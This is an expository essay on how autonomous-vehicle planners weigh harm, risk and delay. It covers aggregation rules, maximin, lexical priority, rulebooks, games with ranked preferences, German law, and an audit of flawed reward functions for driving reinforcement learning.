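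Payoffs must be in a common unit to be summed across people. Each person's scale can have a different zero point, because adding a constant to one person's payoffs raises the sum by the same amount for every option. But the zero points can differ only if the sum covers the same people under each option. A planner that sums payoffs only for the people it would hit implicitly gives everyone else a payoff of zero, so zero has to mean "unhurt" on every scale.

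The worst-off rule requires payoff levels that can be compared across people, so that a designer can tell, for example, whether the first person at 0.5 is worse off than the second at 0.8. It doesn't require a common unit, because applying the same order-preserving transformation to everybody's payoffs never changes who is worst off. A designer who can say that a broken leg leaves a cyclist worse off than a concussion leaves a passenger can apply the rule to them, even if she can't say by how much.

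Choosing the option with the largest product of payoffs requires no common unit, because multiplying the second person's payoffs by 4 multiplies the product by 4 for both options. But it does require a meaningful zero for each person. In the example, adding anything more than 0.05 to the second person's original payoffs switches the choice from Y to X. In models of bargaining, zero is usually what each side gets if the talks fail, but a collision has no such fallback. If zero is certain death, every manoeuvre that is sure to kill somebody has a product of zero, so the rule can't distinguish one death from ten. With negative payoffs, the rule would even choose larger losses over smaller ones, since losses of 3 and 4 multiply to 12 and losses of 1 and 2 multiply to only 2.

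The designer therefore needs a common scale. Giving each person 1 for her best outcome and 0 for her worst can produce absurd results, because one person may have much more at stake than another. Suppose the pedestrian's outcomes range from crossing immediately to dying, and the passenger's range from no delay to a ten-second delay. This scoring counts ten seconds of the passenger's time as much as the pedestrian's life. Including death among the outcomes for both of them removes the absurdity, but the comparison still assumes that the distance from the best outcome to death is the same for everyone.

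Another approach, from Harsanyi's second theorem, uses an imagined observer who has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. She ranks combinations of a situation and a person, such as being the pedestrian in one outcome or the passenger in another. Because she ranks all the combinations together, her payoffs put everybody on one scale. Two observers may still disagree about whether being the pedestrian with a broken leg is worse than being the passenger with a concussion. Pricing everything in money also gives a common unit, but it relies on the moral assumptions described earlier.

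### Chances of survival

Survival probabilities seem to solve the problem without any assumptions. A 90% chance of survival is the same number for a passenger as for a pedestrian, and 0 and 1 mean certain death and certain survival for both. If every survivor arrives unharmed, each person's chance of survival is also a cardinal payoff by the standard gamble.

The original payoffs in the table are easy to interpret if we treat them as survival probabilities. Their sum is the expected number of survivors, which is 1.1 for X and 0.9 for Y. If the two deaths are independent, the product is the chance that both people survive, which is 18% for X and 20% for Y. Under this interpretation, we can't multiply the second person's payoffs by 4, because one of them would become 1.6 and a probability can't exceed 1.

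But using the same range of probabilities, 0 to 1, as a scale of value for everyone assumes that death is an equal loss for each person, whether she is 9 or 90. There are good moral reasons to build a vehicle on that assumption, but it doesn't follow from the fact that everyone's probabilities run from 0 to 1.

Measuring only survival also leaves out injuries that don't kill. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a cyclist a 99% chance of surviving unhurt and a 1% chance of death. Another gives him a 99.5% chance of survival, but he will never walk again if he survives. A planner that counts only survival chooses the second. It also ignores delay and damage, so it can't decide when an ordinary vehicle should yield. It applies only in emergencies where death is the main risk.

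### Protecting the worst off

The best-known principle for protecting the worst off is John Rawls's maximin, which makes the worst position as good as possible. Rawls argued that people would choose this principle behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they will occupy. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (De Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) describes how Derek Leben adapted maximin in his 2017 paper *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. Leben's algorithm uses the veil to conceal information that could bias the choice.

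An algorithm of this kind needs a measure of each person's outcome that can be compared across people, and the chance of survival is an obvious candidate. The results can be hard to accept when many people are at risk. Suppose swerving leaves one person with a 50% chance of survival and endangers nobody else, while going straight spares that person but leaves ten others with a 51% chance each. The worst-off person does slightly better if the car goes straight, so the algorithm selects that option, even though it raises the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to 4.9. Adding more people with a 51% chance to the group of ten would not change its choice.

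A defender might say that each of the ten still has a better chance than the one person would have had, and so has a weaker complaint. That argument is reasonable when two people's prospects are very different, but here they differ by one percentage point, which is less than the likely error in any estimate a vehicle could make in time.

The veil of ignorance doesn't require this choice either. Harsanyi's observer, behind a similar veil, has an equal chance of being any of the eleven people. She has about a 95% chance of surviving if the car swerves and a 55% chance if it goes straight, so she prefers the swerve. Greaves describes Harsanyi as addressing Rawls's question with standard decision theory, whereas Rawls used the "highly non-standard" maximin rule. The veil makes the choice impartial, but somebody still has to choose between maximizing the sum and using maximin.

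### Three policies in one simulated emergency

De Moura and colleagues compare three such rules in simulation without advocating any of them. Their vehicle uses an ordinary planner until every available action leads to a collision, then switches to one of the three rules.

All three policies measure harm as the change in a road user's velocity during the impact, multiplied by a number for physical vulnerability. In a crash between two cars, the lighter one changes speed more and so suffers more harm. A pedestrian takes on the speed of the car that hits her, and the car suffers no harm. The vehicle's steering may not work exactly as intended, so each policy uses expected harm, which averages over the possible results.

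- The contractarian policy, based on Rawls, first finds the action that spreads harm most evenly. It then reduces the largest harm as far as it can without making anyone else worse off than under that action.
- The utilitarian policy minimises total harm.
- The egalitarian policy multiplies each road user's harm by the square of its distance from the average, and minimises the total of the results.

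In the test, two pedestrians step into the road and an oncoming car blocks the other lane. The autonomous vehicle hits a pedestrian under every policy, at 4 metres per second under the contractarian policy, 3.1 under the utilitarian and 4.5 under the egalitarian. The table gives the expected harms of the action each policy chose and of one alternative it rejected.

| Policy | Action | Self-driving vehicle | Oncoming car | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian |
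|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | Chosen | 0.38 | 0.73 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| | Rejected | 3.49 | 6.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | Chosen | 0.36 | 0.69 | 3.90 | 0 |
| | Rejected | 3.55 | 6.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | Chosen | 0.43 | 0.82 | 4.91 | 4.60 |
| | Rejected | 0.39 | 0.74 | 4.69 | 0 |

The contractarian and utilitarian policies hit pedestrians because of how they compare harm between people. De Moura and colleagues wanted to base the vulnerability numbers on the risk of death at different speeds. The speeds in the test were too low for the available data to show a difference, so they set every number to 1. A sudden change in velocity of 4 metres per second therefore counts as the same harm to a pedestrian as to a car with someone belted inside.

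The contractarian policy would hit the oncoming car instead if pedestrians were about 1.5 times as vulnerable, going by the actions listed in the paper. The utilitarian policy would do so at about 2.4 times. Both figures seem modest for someone without a car to protect her. De Moura and colleagues suggest that future work use the probability of serious injury, which would show differences at lower speeds.

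The measure also counts each vehicle as one road user, however many people are in it, so a full minibus has the same weight as a car with only a driver. The utilitarian policy therefore minimises total harm to road users counted this way, rather than total harm to people.

The three impact speeds are weaker evidence of differences between the policies than they appear. De Moura and colleagues state that the vehicle is in the same state when each policy takes over, but the same action has different expected harms in the three runs. Braking while steering hard to one side has an expected harm to the first pedestrian of 0 in the contractarian run, 3.90 in the utilitarian run and 3.34 in the egalitarian run. Given the figures from either the contractarian or the utilitarian run, those two policies would have chosen the same action.

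The egalitarian result is the most troubling because the chosen action is worse for all four road users than the rejected one. In the rejected action, the first pedestrian's harm is far above the average and accounts for about 49 of the 50 points in the policy's score. In the chosen action, the car also hits the second pedestrian, which raises the average, so the first pedestrian's harm exceeds it by less. Her contribution falls to about 24, the second pedestrian adds about 17, and the total drops to 46. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this policy has worse consequences than the others in their example and suggest trying a different formula. The fault lies in rewarding equality even when nobody gains from it, and any formula that does this can lead the car to harm an extra person to make the levels of harm more equal.

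### Adding the rules together

A designer who dislikes the results of each rule alone may weight and combine them. For example, a planner could minimise the total risk to everyone plus five times the largest risk to any one person. Suppose one manoeuvre exposes one person to a 10% risk of serious injury and another exposes several people to a 5% risk each. The first scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.60. The second scores 0.25 plus 0.05 for each person exposed, which comes to 0.55 for six people and 0.65 for eight. So the planner will expose up to six people to the smaller risk to spare one person the larger. If it minimised only the total risk, it would expose only one person, and if it minimised only the largest individual risk, it would expose any number.

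This is a more useful way to discuss the weight than asking whether 5 sounds right. It also shows how easily a weight's meaning can change. If the designer replaces the total risk with the average over everyone nearby, and 20 people are nearby, the first manoeuvre gets a penalty of 0.505. Exposing all 20 people to a 5% risk gets a penalty of only 0.30, so the planner chooses that instead, although the expected number of injuries rises from 0.1 to 1. The weight is still 5, but unexposed bystanders lower the average without lowering the largest risk. A planner tuned on quiet streets would therefore give the worst-off person more priority in a crowd, without anyone having chosen this.

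## Absolute priorities and ranked rules

A weight of 5 can change its meaning in a crowd, so a designer may not want to weigh some concerns against each other at all. Many people believe that no saving of time or property can justify injuring someone. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters matter only if the first letters are the same. A vehicle with this priority compares manoeuvres by the harm they do to people, and considers delay only when that harm is equal.

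### Why no weight is large enough

When outcomes are certain, ordinary numbers can imitate lexical priority. Let the cost of an outcome be *Wh* + *l*, where *h* is the harm to people, *l* is the delay and *W* is a weight. Suppose two outcomes that differ in harm always differ by at least *s*, and delays never differ by more than *L*. The less harmful outcome then gains at least *Ws* from the harm term and loses at most *L* from the delay term. It always has the lower cost if

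*W* > *L* / *s*.

For example, if delays range from 0 to 600 seconds and harm is the number of people injured, *L* is 600, *s* is 1, and a weight of 601 is enough. One injury with no delay then has a penalty of 601, which is more than the 600 for the longest delay with no injuries. Each higher priority needs a larger weight. If a crash can injure up to five people, the combined penalty for injuries and delay can reach 5 × 601 + 600 = 3,605, so a death needs a weight above 3,605.

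The formula gives no finite weight if delay has no upper limit, or if harm can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, as it can when the designer measures harm by impact speed.

Risk creates the same difficulty, because even if injuries come in whole numbers, the chance of an injury can be as small as you like. With the weight of 601, a vehicle would accept up to a one in 601 chance of injuring somebody to save a single second. To save ten minutes, it would accept a chance of 99.8%. If a delay counts 1 and a harm counts 1,000,000, the vehicle accepts any risk of harm below one in a million to avoid the delay. A fixed penalty for crashes, such as −100, is also a weight of this kind.

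No other choice of payoffs avoids this. Suppose a clear road is worth 1, yielding is worth 0.9 and a collision is worth −*M*. Driving on with a chance *q* of a collision has an expected payoff of 1 − *q*(1 + *M*). Whatever *M* is, this equals 0.95 when *q* is 0.05/(1 + *M*), which is more than the 0.9 from yielding, so the vehicle drives on. But strict priority requires it to yield whenever *q* is above zero. A vehicle that follows strict priority violates the continuity axiom, since no mixture of a clear road and a collision is exactly as good to it as yielding.

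Setting the payoff for a collision to minus infinity forbids every risk of one, but it also gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision the same expected payoff as a certain collision, so the vehicle has no reason to prefer the safer manoeuvre. A better representation gives each manoeuvre two numbers, expected harm and expected delay, and compares delays only when the expected harms are equal. This ranking violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms.

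A further problem is that payoffs can turn a moral duty, which usually concerns what the vehicle itself does, into a goal of minimising the total number of breaches. Suppose a designer treats "do not hit anyone" as a duty and subtracts a large amount for each person the vehicle hits. If hitting one person now would prevent the same vehicle from hitting two people a moment later, hitting the one has the higher payoff. Many people who believe in such a duty would say that it forbids this, just as a duty not to kill forbids killing one person to prevent two killings.

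### Getting a strict vehicle to move

If every trip carries some risk of injuring somebody, a vehicle that gives avoiding injury strict priority over avoiding delay never sets off. Even if it has to travel, delay has almost no influence on its choice of route, because two routes are hardly ever exactly equal in risk. It would take an hour-long route with a 0.99-in-a-million chance of an injury over a ten-minute route with a one-in-a-million chance.

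People who say that saving time can't justify harm presumably accept that people will drive. They may mean that knowingly harming someone is wrong but ordinary risks are acceptable. A designer who agrees still has to say where ordinary risk ends, and there are several ways to do that.

She could have the vehicle ignore any chance of injury below a threshold, such as one in a million. But small risks add up. A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 18,000 in half an hour. If each adds a risk just under the threshold, the trip's total could reach almost 1.8%. Applying the threshold to the whole trip prevents this, but the vehicle may then have to drive more cautiously near the end because earlier decisions have used up the allowed risk. Even then, a million trips with a one-in-a-million risk each would injure one person on average.

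She could instead treat two risks as equal if they are close enough. Suppose the tolerance is one in a million and the vehicle has three options:

| Manoeuvre | Chance of injury, per million | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 20 seconds |
| Slow down | 0.6 | 10 seconds |
| Drive on | 1.2 | None |

Slowing down beats stopping because their risks differ by no more than the tolerance and slowing down causes less delay. Driving on beats slowing down for the same reason. But stopping beats driving on because its risk is lower by more than the tolerance. These preferences form a cycle, so no payoff function can represent them.

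The vehicle can avoid the circle by considering only manoeuvres whose risk is within one in a million of the safest one's, and choosing the quickest of those. If it can stop, slow down or drive on, this rule makes it slow down. If something behind the vehicle makes stopping impossible, slowing down becomes the safest option, driving on falls within the tolerance, and the vehicle drives on. It then takes twice the risk it would have taken with stopping available, even though it would not have chosen to stop.

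A hard constraint rules out every manoeuvre whose risk exceeds a limit. In an emergency, when all the manoeuvres are dangerous, it may leave the vehicle with no options, so the designer also has to write a fallback. With only this constraint, the vehicle would accept a risk just below the limit to save one second. The designer can prevent this by giving risks below the limit a finite weight. Combining a limit with a weight seems the most workable of these repairs, although the designer then has to justify two numbers that the moral principle doesn't contain.

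### Rulebooks

Many engineers who want strict priorities leave risk aside at first and rank what can happen. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the approach of nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule in a rulebook scores every possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. The rulebook ranks the rules by importance but can leave some pairs unranked.

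One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a more important rule on which it does better. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four ways to deal with an obstacle in the road. A 1 means that the path violates the rule:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
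| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go around it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go around it by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The most important rule is not to be blocked, and the least important is to take a short path. If the rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, staying behind the obstacle is the worst option, the shorter way around is better than the longer one, and squeezing past is neither better nor worse than going around. Squeezing past becomes the best option if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and the shorter way around becomes the best if clearance ranks above lane keeping.

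A regulator can publish an incomplete rulebook for manufacturers to finish. Censi and colleagues allow three kinds of change: ranking two rules that were unranked, merging two equally important rules into one, and adding a rule below all the others. They prove that none of these can reverse a strict preference in the original rulebook. A manufacturer that adds a comfort rule at the bottom can't make the vehicle trade safety for comfort, at least when outcomes are known with certainty. For the vehicle to reach a decision, the manufacturer's changes must settle the comparisons that the regulator left open. Censi and colleagues' production software had about 15 rules, and they estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

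In one experiment, the ranking of collisions determines which car a self-driving car hits. It is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two cars appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. It can't stop in time. If all collisions count alike, it swerves and hits the car in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that would be its own fault takes priority over avoiding those caused by somebody else, it stays in its lane and hits the car driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

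Taken literally, this ranking would let the car hit someone at full speed to avoid a gentle bump for which it would be liable. Censi and colleagues say that priorities about safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, rather than from engineers. That seems right, but the public would need to know that a strict ranking has no exception for extreme cases unless somebody adds one.

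When the rules are completely ranked and outcomes are certain, the size of a violation doesn't matter. Squaring every impact speed, for example, would leave the vehicle's choices unchanged. Size matters again when a designer merges rules. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues add the penalty for changing lanes near an intersection to a multiple of the penalty for turning sharply, and the multiple affects which path the car takes. Somebody also has to choose the minimum distance from obstacles, which determines when two paths both comply fully, and so how often less important rules have any influence.

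Rulebooks also rank completed courses of events, whereas a vehicle chooses between manoeuvres that could each end in several ways. In their experiment, Censi and colleagues measure violations of the collision rule by the expected speed at impact. If a planner used expected violations for every risk in ordinary traffic, two manoeuvres would almost never tie on the collision rule, so the rules below it would have almost no effect on the choice. The designer would again need a threshold or tolerance.

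### A reward that preserves the ranking

*N* rules can be kept or broken in 2^*N* combinations, so checking them can take a long time. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) avoid this by turning a completely ranked list of rules into a single reward. A trajectory that keeps the most important rule gets a higher reward than any that breaks it, whatever happens to the other rules. If two trajectories both keep it or both break it, the next rule decides, and so on down the list.

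Keeping the least important rule earns a bonus of *w*, keeping the next one earns *w*², and so on up the list. If *w* is above 2, each bonus is larger than the sum of all the lower ones. With three rules and *w* = 2.01, the bonuses are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so the top bonus exceeds the sum of the others by 2.07. Veer and colleagues also add the average margin by which the trajectory keeps or breaks the rules, scaled so that it can change the reward by at most *w*. This term can break ties but can't reverse the ranking. The method applies the weight derivation above at every level, and it works because the bonus for keeping each rule is fixed.

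The planner works in two stages:

1. It combines two accelerations with three steering angles at each of five points in time, which gives 6^5 = 7,776 trajectories, and picks the one with the highest reward.
2. It improves that trajectory by making small adjustments that raise the reward.

In simulated traffic, the planner produced 7 to 10 plans a second. When a stationary car blocked its lane and it couldn't stop in time, it crossed a dashed line if the next lane had a gap, and otherwise crossed a solid line onto the shoulder. When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped, breaking the minimum-speed rule instead of leaving its lane.

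The second stage needs a reward that changes smoothly, so Veer and colleagues replace the sudden jump between breaking and keeping a rule with a steep curve. This can reverse the priorities near the boundary. With two rules and the settings they use to plot the reward, a trajectory that narrowly breaks the more important rule, by 0.01, and clearly keeps the other, by 0.5, gets a reward of about 4.0. A trajectory that narrowly keeps the more important rule and clearly breaks the other gets about 2.1. Their collision rule covers a 10-by-4-metre zone around each other car, so narrowly breaking it needn't mean a crash.

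Veer and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work, with good reason. The bonuses they assign to rules put outcomes in the right order, but nobody chose the gaps between them for weighing risks. In their six-rule list for ordinary roads, avoiding a collision has a bonus of 65.9 and not crossing a solid line has a bonus of 32.8. Leaving aside the tie-breaking term, a planner that averaged these rewards over possible results would accept nearly a 50% chance of a collision rather than certainly cross the line.

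Raising *w* to a million would reduce the acceptable chance to one in a million, but the top bonus would then be 10^36. Computers usually store such numbers to about 16 digits, so the lower bonuses would be lost to rounding in the sum. The designer could instead raise only the bonus for avoiding collisions, to about 33 million, but she would then be choosing an exchange rate between collisions and lane lines, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

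### Drivers with ranked concerns

A planner that treats other road users' behaviour as fixed ignores how they will respond. Zanardi, Mion and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Driving Games with Lexicographic Preferences and Socially Efficient Nash Equilibria*, study games in which every driver puts a shared interest in avoiding collisions first and personal costs second. When each driver's personal cost depends only on her own action, one calculation gives an equilibrium by minimising the shared collision cost and then choosing, among the solutions, the one with the lowest sum of personal costs.

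No driver can do better by changing her action alone. To do so, she would have to lower the collision cost, or leave it unchanged and lower her own personal cost. Nobody else's personal cost would change, so the new combination would be better than the one the calculation found, which is impossible because that one was already the best.

In the crossing game, the shared cost rules out both players going. If waiting delays the pedestrian by 10 seconds and yielding delays the vehicle by 6, the solution is for the pedestrian to go and the vehicle to stop. If the vehicle has four passengers and the designer counts each one's delay, yielding adds 24 seconds of delay, and the solution is for the pedestrian to wait. Both outcomes are equilibria, but deciding which is "socially efficient" requires a common unit for different people's time. An insider-first vehicle doesn't fit this kind of game, because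 it ranks a possible collision above yielding.

If the pedestrian can't tell which type of vehicle is coming and avoiding a collision has lexical priority for her, the threshold share is exactly 1. A single insider-first vehicle would then keep her at the kerb, however large the city. Strict priority also removes the mixed equilibrium on a street with only outsider-first vehicles that share her strict priority, because a vehicle stops if there is any chance she will step out, and she waits if there is any chance it will go.

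Some games with strict priorities have no equilibrium, even if players can randomise. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) identifies this as an important difference from games with ordinary numerical payoffs. It happens in the earlier example of a police car that can watch only one of two roads, if the speeding driver cares first about not being caught and second about time. If the police watch each road half the time, his chance of being caught is the same on both, so he always takes the faster one. The police then always watch that road, so he switches to the other, and they follow him. With a finite fine, the game has an equilibrium. If being caught costs him $200 and the faster road saves him time worth $2, the police watch the faster road 50.5% of the time, which makes him indifferent between the two roads.

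*On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2021) proposes a looser equilibrium for such cases, in which a player who deviates to gain on one concern indirectly loses on a more important one. The speeding driver's extra use of the fast road would fit if the police noticed it. But this depends on predicting what happens afterwards, and a vehicle at a crossing may never meet the same pedestrian again.

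*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) allows any number of ranked objectives. Each player first does as well as possible on her most important objective. She then pursues the next one only as far as it doesn't worsen the first, and continues down her list. Because these problems are nested, Lee and colleagues derive the conditions for a solution one level at a time, then look for a solution that meets every player's conditions at once. They report that the method reliably converged to equilibria that respected each player's ranking. *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference* (2026) offers a reformulation that is easier to compute.

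The objectives are still numerical functions, but the priority between levels doesn't depend on how a designer scales them. Size can still matter in the computation, because a solver finds the optimum of the most important objective only approximately and has to allow some small loss there before it turns to the next one. That allowance is a tolerance like the one discussed above. Avoiding collisions may also be outside the ranking. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) describes it as a constraint shared by all the players, so somebody has to decide how close counts as a collision.

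A lawmaker may be unwilling to rank every objective. *Posetal Games* (2021) therefore lets players leave some objectives unranked, as in a rulebook, and gives two conditions under which a game with finitely many actions has a pure equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can switch to an outcome she strictly prefers, but she may be able to switch to one that she can't compare with her present outcome. If a player later ranks two objectives that she had left unranked, she keeps all her strict preferences, so she still prefers any change of action that she preferred before. Further ranking can therefore remove equilibria, possibly all of them, but can't create new ones.

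*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn maritime traffic rules into a game. The rules cover pairs of vessels, so a vessel may have to hold its course for one that is overtaking it and, at the same time, turn away for another that is crossing. The law puts avoiding collisions above following these rules to the letter, but doesn't specify which rule to break. The paper's method has regulators partially rank general concerns once, then derives each vessel's preferences in a particular encounter from that ranking. Shipowners can add private objectives without creating equilibria that the legal ranking had excluded.

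They tested seven encounters, each involving two to four vessels. For every broken rule, they could show either that a legal requirement of higher or unranked priority had forced the violation, or that no available action would have kept the rule. That is an advantage over weighted sums, where an inspector may find only that one total was slightly larger than another. But the evidence comes from these few encounters at sea, and streets have many more participants, most of whom don't run planning software.

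### Ranking people and their claims

Some proposals rank the people a vehicle might harm. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) sets out Ethical Valence Theory for emergencies in which every action harms somebody. Each road user has a claim not to be hurt, and a worse injury makes the claim stronger. Each also has a valence, a rank meant to reflect how acceptable the public would find protecting that person. In the paper's illustration, a young pedestrian ranks highest, followed by an old pedestrian, a young passenger, an old passenger, an adult pedestrian and an adult passenger.

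Groups are ranked by their highest-ranking members. In the worked example, a car with one young and one old passenger outranks a car with one young and two adult passengers. The young passengers cancel out, leaving one old passenger, who outranks the two adults and would also outrank twenty.

A "moral profile" sets how the vehicle weighs its passengers against everyone else. Under risk-averse altruism, it protects the road user with the highest valence unless doing so puts its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless doing so puts someone of higher valence at severe risk. Evans and colleagues define severe risk by the change in velocity in the crash, with a limit of 7.78 metres per second for a head-on crash and 6.94 for a pedestrian.

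In the example, the vehicle must hit a young pedestrian, an oncoming car or a wall:

| Vehicle's initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 metres per second | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |
| 15 metres per second | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |

At the lower speed, the profiles do what their names suggest. At the higher speed, hitting the wall or the other car would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic vehicle protects them and hits the pedestrian. For the egoistic vehicle, hitting the pedestrian or the other car would put someone of higher valence at severe risk, so it hits the wall, even though this is the worst option for its own passengers. The name "egoism" would therefore probably mislead a buyer who chose that profile to protect her family.

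The reversal depends entirely on the limits. An altruistic vehicle protects the pedestrian if it would hit the wall at 7.7 metres per second, but protects its passengers if it would hit the wall at 7.9. Evans and colleagues typically call an injury severe when the crash has a 10% chance of causing serious injury, so a different percentage would change who gets hurt. The vehicle also needs numbers to compare harms within each profile, and it uses the same kind of expected harm as the three policies de Moura and colleagues simulated.

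Evans and colleagues don't claim to have found the right ranking, and they discuss how one could backfire. If vehicles avoided motorcyclists without helmets because they are more vulnerable, wearing a helmet would make a rider more likely to be hit. If vehicles favoured riders with helmets, they would seem to punish those without.

Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank concerns instead of people, and let the owner choose between six ethical settings. Their eight concerns include harming as few people as possible, keeping the worst injury as mild as possible, and not harming passengers or people outside. The table shows the most important ones under each setting:

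| Setting | Order of concerns |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Fewest people harmed > mildest injuries > passengers = people outside |
| Distributive justice | Mildest injuries > fewest people harmed > passengers = people outside |
| Deontological | People outside = children or incapacitated people on board > fewest people harmed > mildest injuries > other passengers |
| Kantian | People outside > fewest people harmed > passengers > mildest injuries |
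| Altruism | People outside > passengers > fewest people harmed > mildest injuries |
| Ethical egoism | Passengers > people outside > fewest people harmed > mildest injuries |

Every setting ranks people above animals and animals above objects. The table makes the settings easy to compare, but strict ranking fits some of the theories badly. The "utilitarian" order puts the number of people harmed first, so a vehicle following it would kill one person to avoid bruising two, whereas a utilitarian would add up the harm and choose to bruise the two.

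The egoistic order has a different problem. Millan Blanquel and colleagues allow it only when as many people are outside the vehicle as inside, because they think one life can't be worth more than two. Whenever the numbers differ, harming the fewest people comes first. They also write that the vehicle should choose the manoeuvre that meets the most constraints. If every constraint counted equally, sparing an animal and an object could outweigh sparing a person, and the ranking would have no effect. They planned to test the orders in simulation, which should expose conflicts like these.

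### A ranking in law

German law imposes part of such a ranking. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a self-driving vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when it can't avoid harming at least one of several protected interests. If every option endangers a human life, the system must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

A German ethics commission had taken a similar position in 2017. Evans and colleagues quote its ban on "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". They accept that this would seem to leave only circumstantial categories, such as cyclist and pedestrian, which excludes their own illustrative ranking by age. The deontological setting of Millan Blanquel and colleagues has a similar difficulty because it protects children on board ahead of adults. They defend this priority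 by arguing that children haven't agreed to the risk of travelling, but the vehicle would still be sorting people by age.

The German ranking is clear when the outcomes are certain. A car that must hit either a person or a parked van should hit the van. The ranking is less clear when staying in the lane has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone and swerving would certainly wreck the van. If the priority of life covers every risk, the car must always swerve, and in ordinary traffic it would face the same problem as the vehicle that never sets off. If the priority covers only serious risks, someone has to decide how large a risk must be to count.

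The ban on personal characteristics also doesn't obviously settle whether a vehicle should rank a passenger's life above, below or equal to a pedestrian's, because sitting in a car is a circumstance, not a personal characteristic.

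## Checking a payoff function before relying on it

A designer may base a payoff function on a statute or a table of injury costs, but someone else has to judge the function itself. A reviewer learns little from the weights alone, because a penalty of 100 may be severe or trivial depending on what the vehicle can gain by taking the risk. She learns more by calculating what the vehicle would do under the function, which often takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

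### The crash rate at which parking is just as good

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked published reward functions in this way. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They examined ten closely and wrote to the researchers to fill gaps in the descriptions. One of the ten tasks apparently allowed no collisions, which left nine functions to check.

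For each function, they added up the reward for three trips. The vehicle either reaches its destination, stays parked, or drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rank the completed trip first and the crash last, but seven of the nine functions give the crash a higher score than staying parked. These are three of the seven, followed by the two that get the order right:

| Task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Completed trip |
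|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in CARLA, an open simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with traffic lights | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the last row, the paper's appendix prints −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342, and the final result that Knox and colleagues report for this function matches that figure, so the printed one looks like a slip.)

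Most of the faulty functions do penalise collisions, but the rewards for making progress add up to far more. In the CARLA function, each metre towards the destination earns 1. As Knox and colleagues describe it, damage runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.00002, so wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. (One of the seven comes from a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.)

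Comparing two whole trips is an ordinal check, because it asks only which total is higher. A function can pass it and still accept terrible gambles. To find those, Knox and colleagues used the standard gamble from the first section, with staying parked as the middle outcome. Let *S*, *I* and *C* be the scores for success, staying idle and crashing. By the same algebra as for the threshold share, driving and parking come out equal when the chance of success is (*I* − *C*) / (*S* − *C*). The number of successful trips per crash is then

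(*I* − *C*) / (*S* − *I*).

For the intersection, this is 9.1/1.8, or about five successful turns per crash. Each turn is roughly 20 metres long and a crash happens halfway through one, so driving scores at least as well as not driving if the vehicle covers at least 0.11 km per collision. For the crowd, the threshold is 1.02 km, the strictest of the nine. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a vehicle that just meets it crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

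The two standards require very different collision penalties in the roundabout function. Raising the penalty from 10 to 662 would put the crash below staying parked, which is enough to pass the ordinal check. For driving to break even with parking at the crash rate of an average American driver, the penalty would have to be about 2.6 billion. That rate is one vehicle in a crash for every 160,000 miles driven in 2009 (Goodall, 2014, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*). The penalty has to be so large because each completed trip of 125 metres scores 1,275 more than staying parked.

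Time can also affect these gambles unintentionally. The crowd function subtracts 1 for every second before the vehicle arrives, and Knox and colleagues assumed that a parked vehicle would incur this penalty for two minutes, the limit the original researchers used in simulation. Without that limit, a vehicle parked for more than 39 minutes would score lower than one that had crashed, and the function would fail the ordinal check even with the same weights.

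### What the break-even rate leaves open

Engineers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. Software that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn that never moving gives the highest payoff. Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the task with the method of learning it. The designer can define the task with the proper penalty, but start training with a smaller one and raise it as the driving improves. They say a good starting policy may also help, but leave it to future research to show that such methods work in practice.

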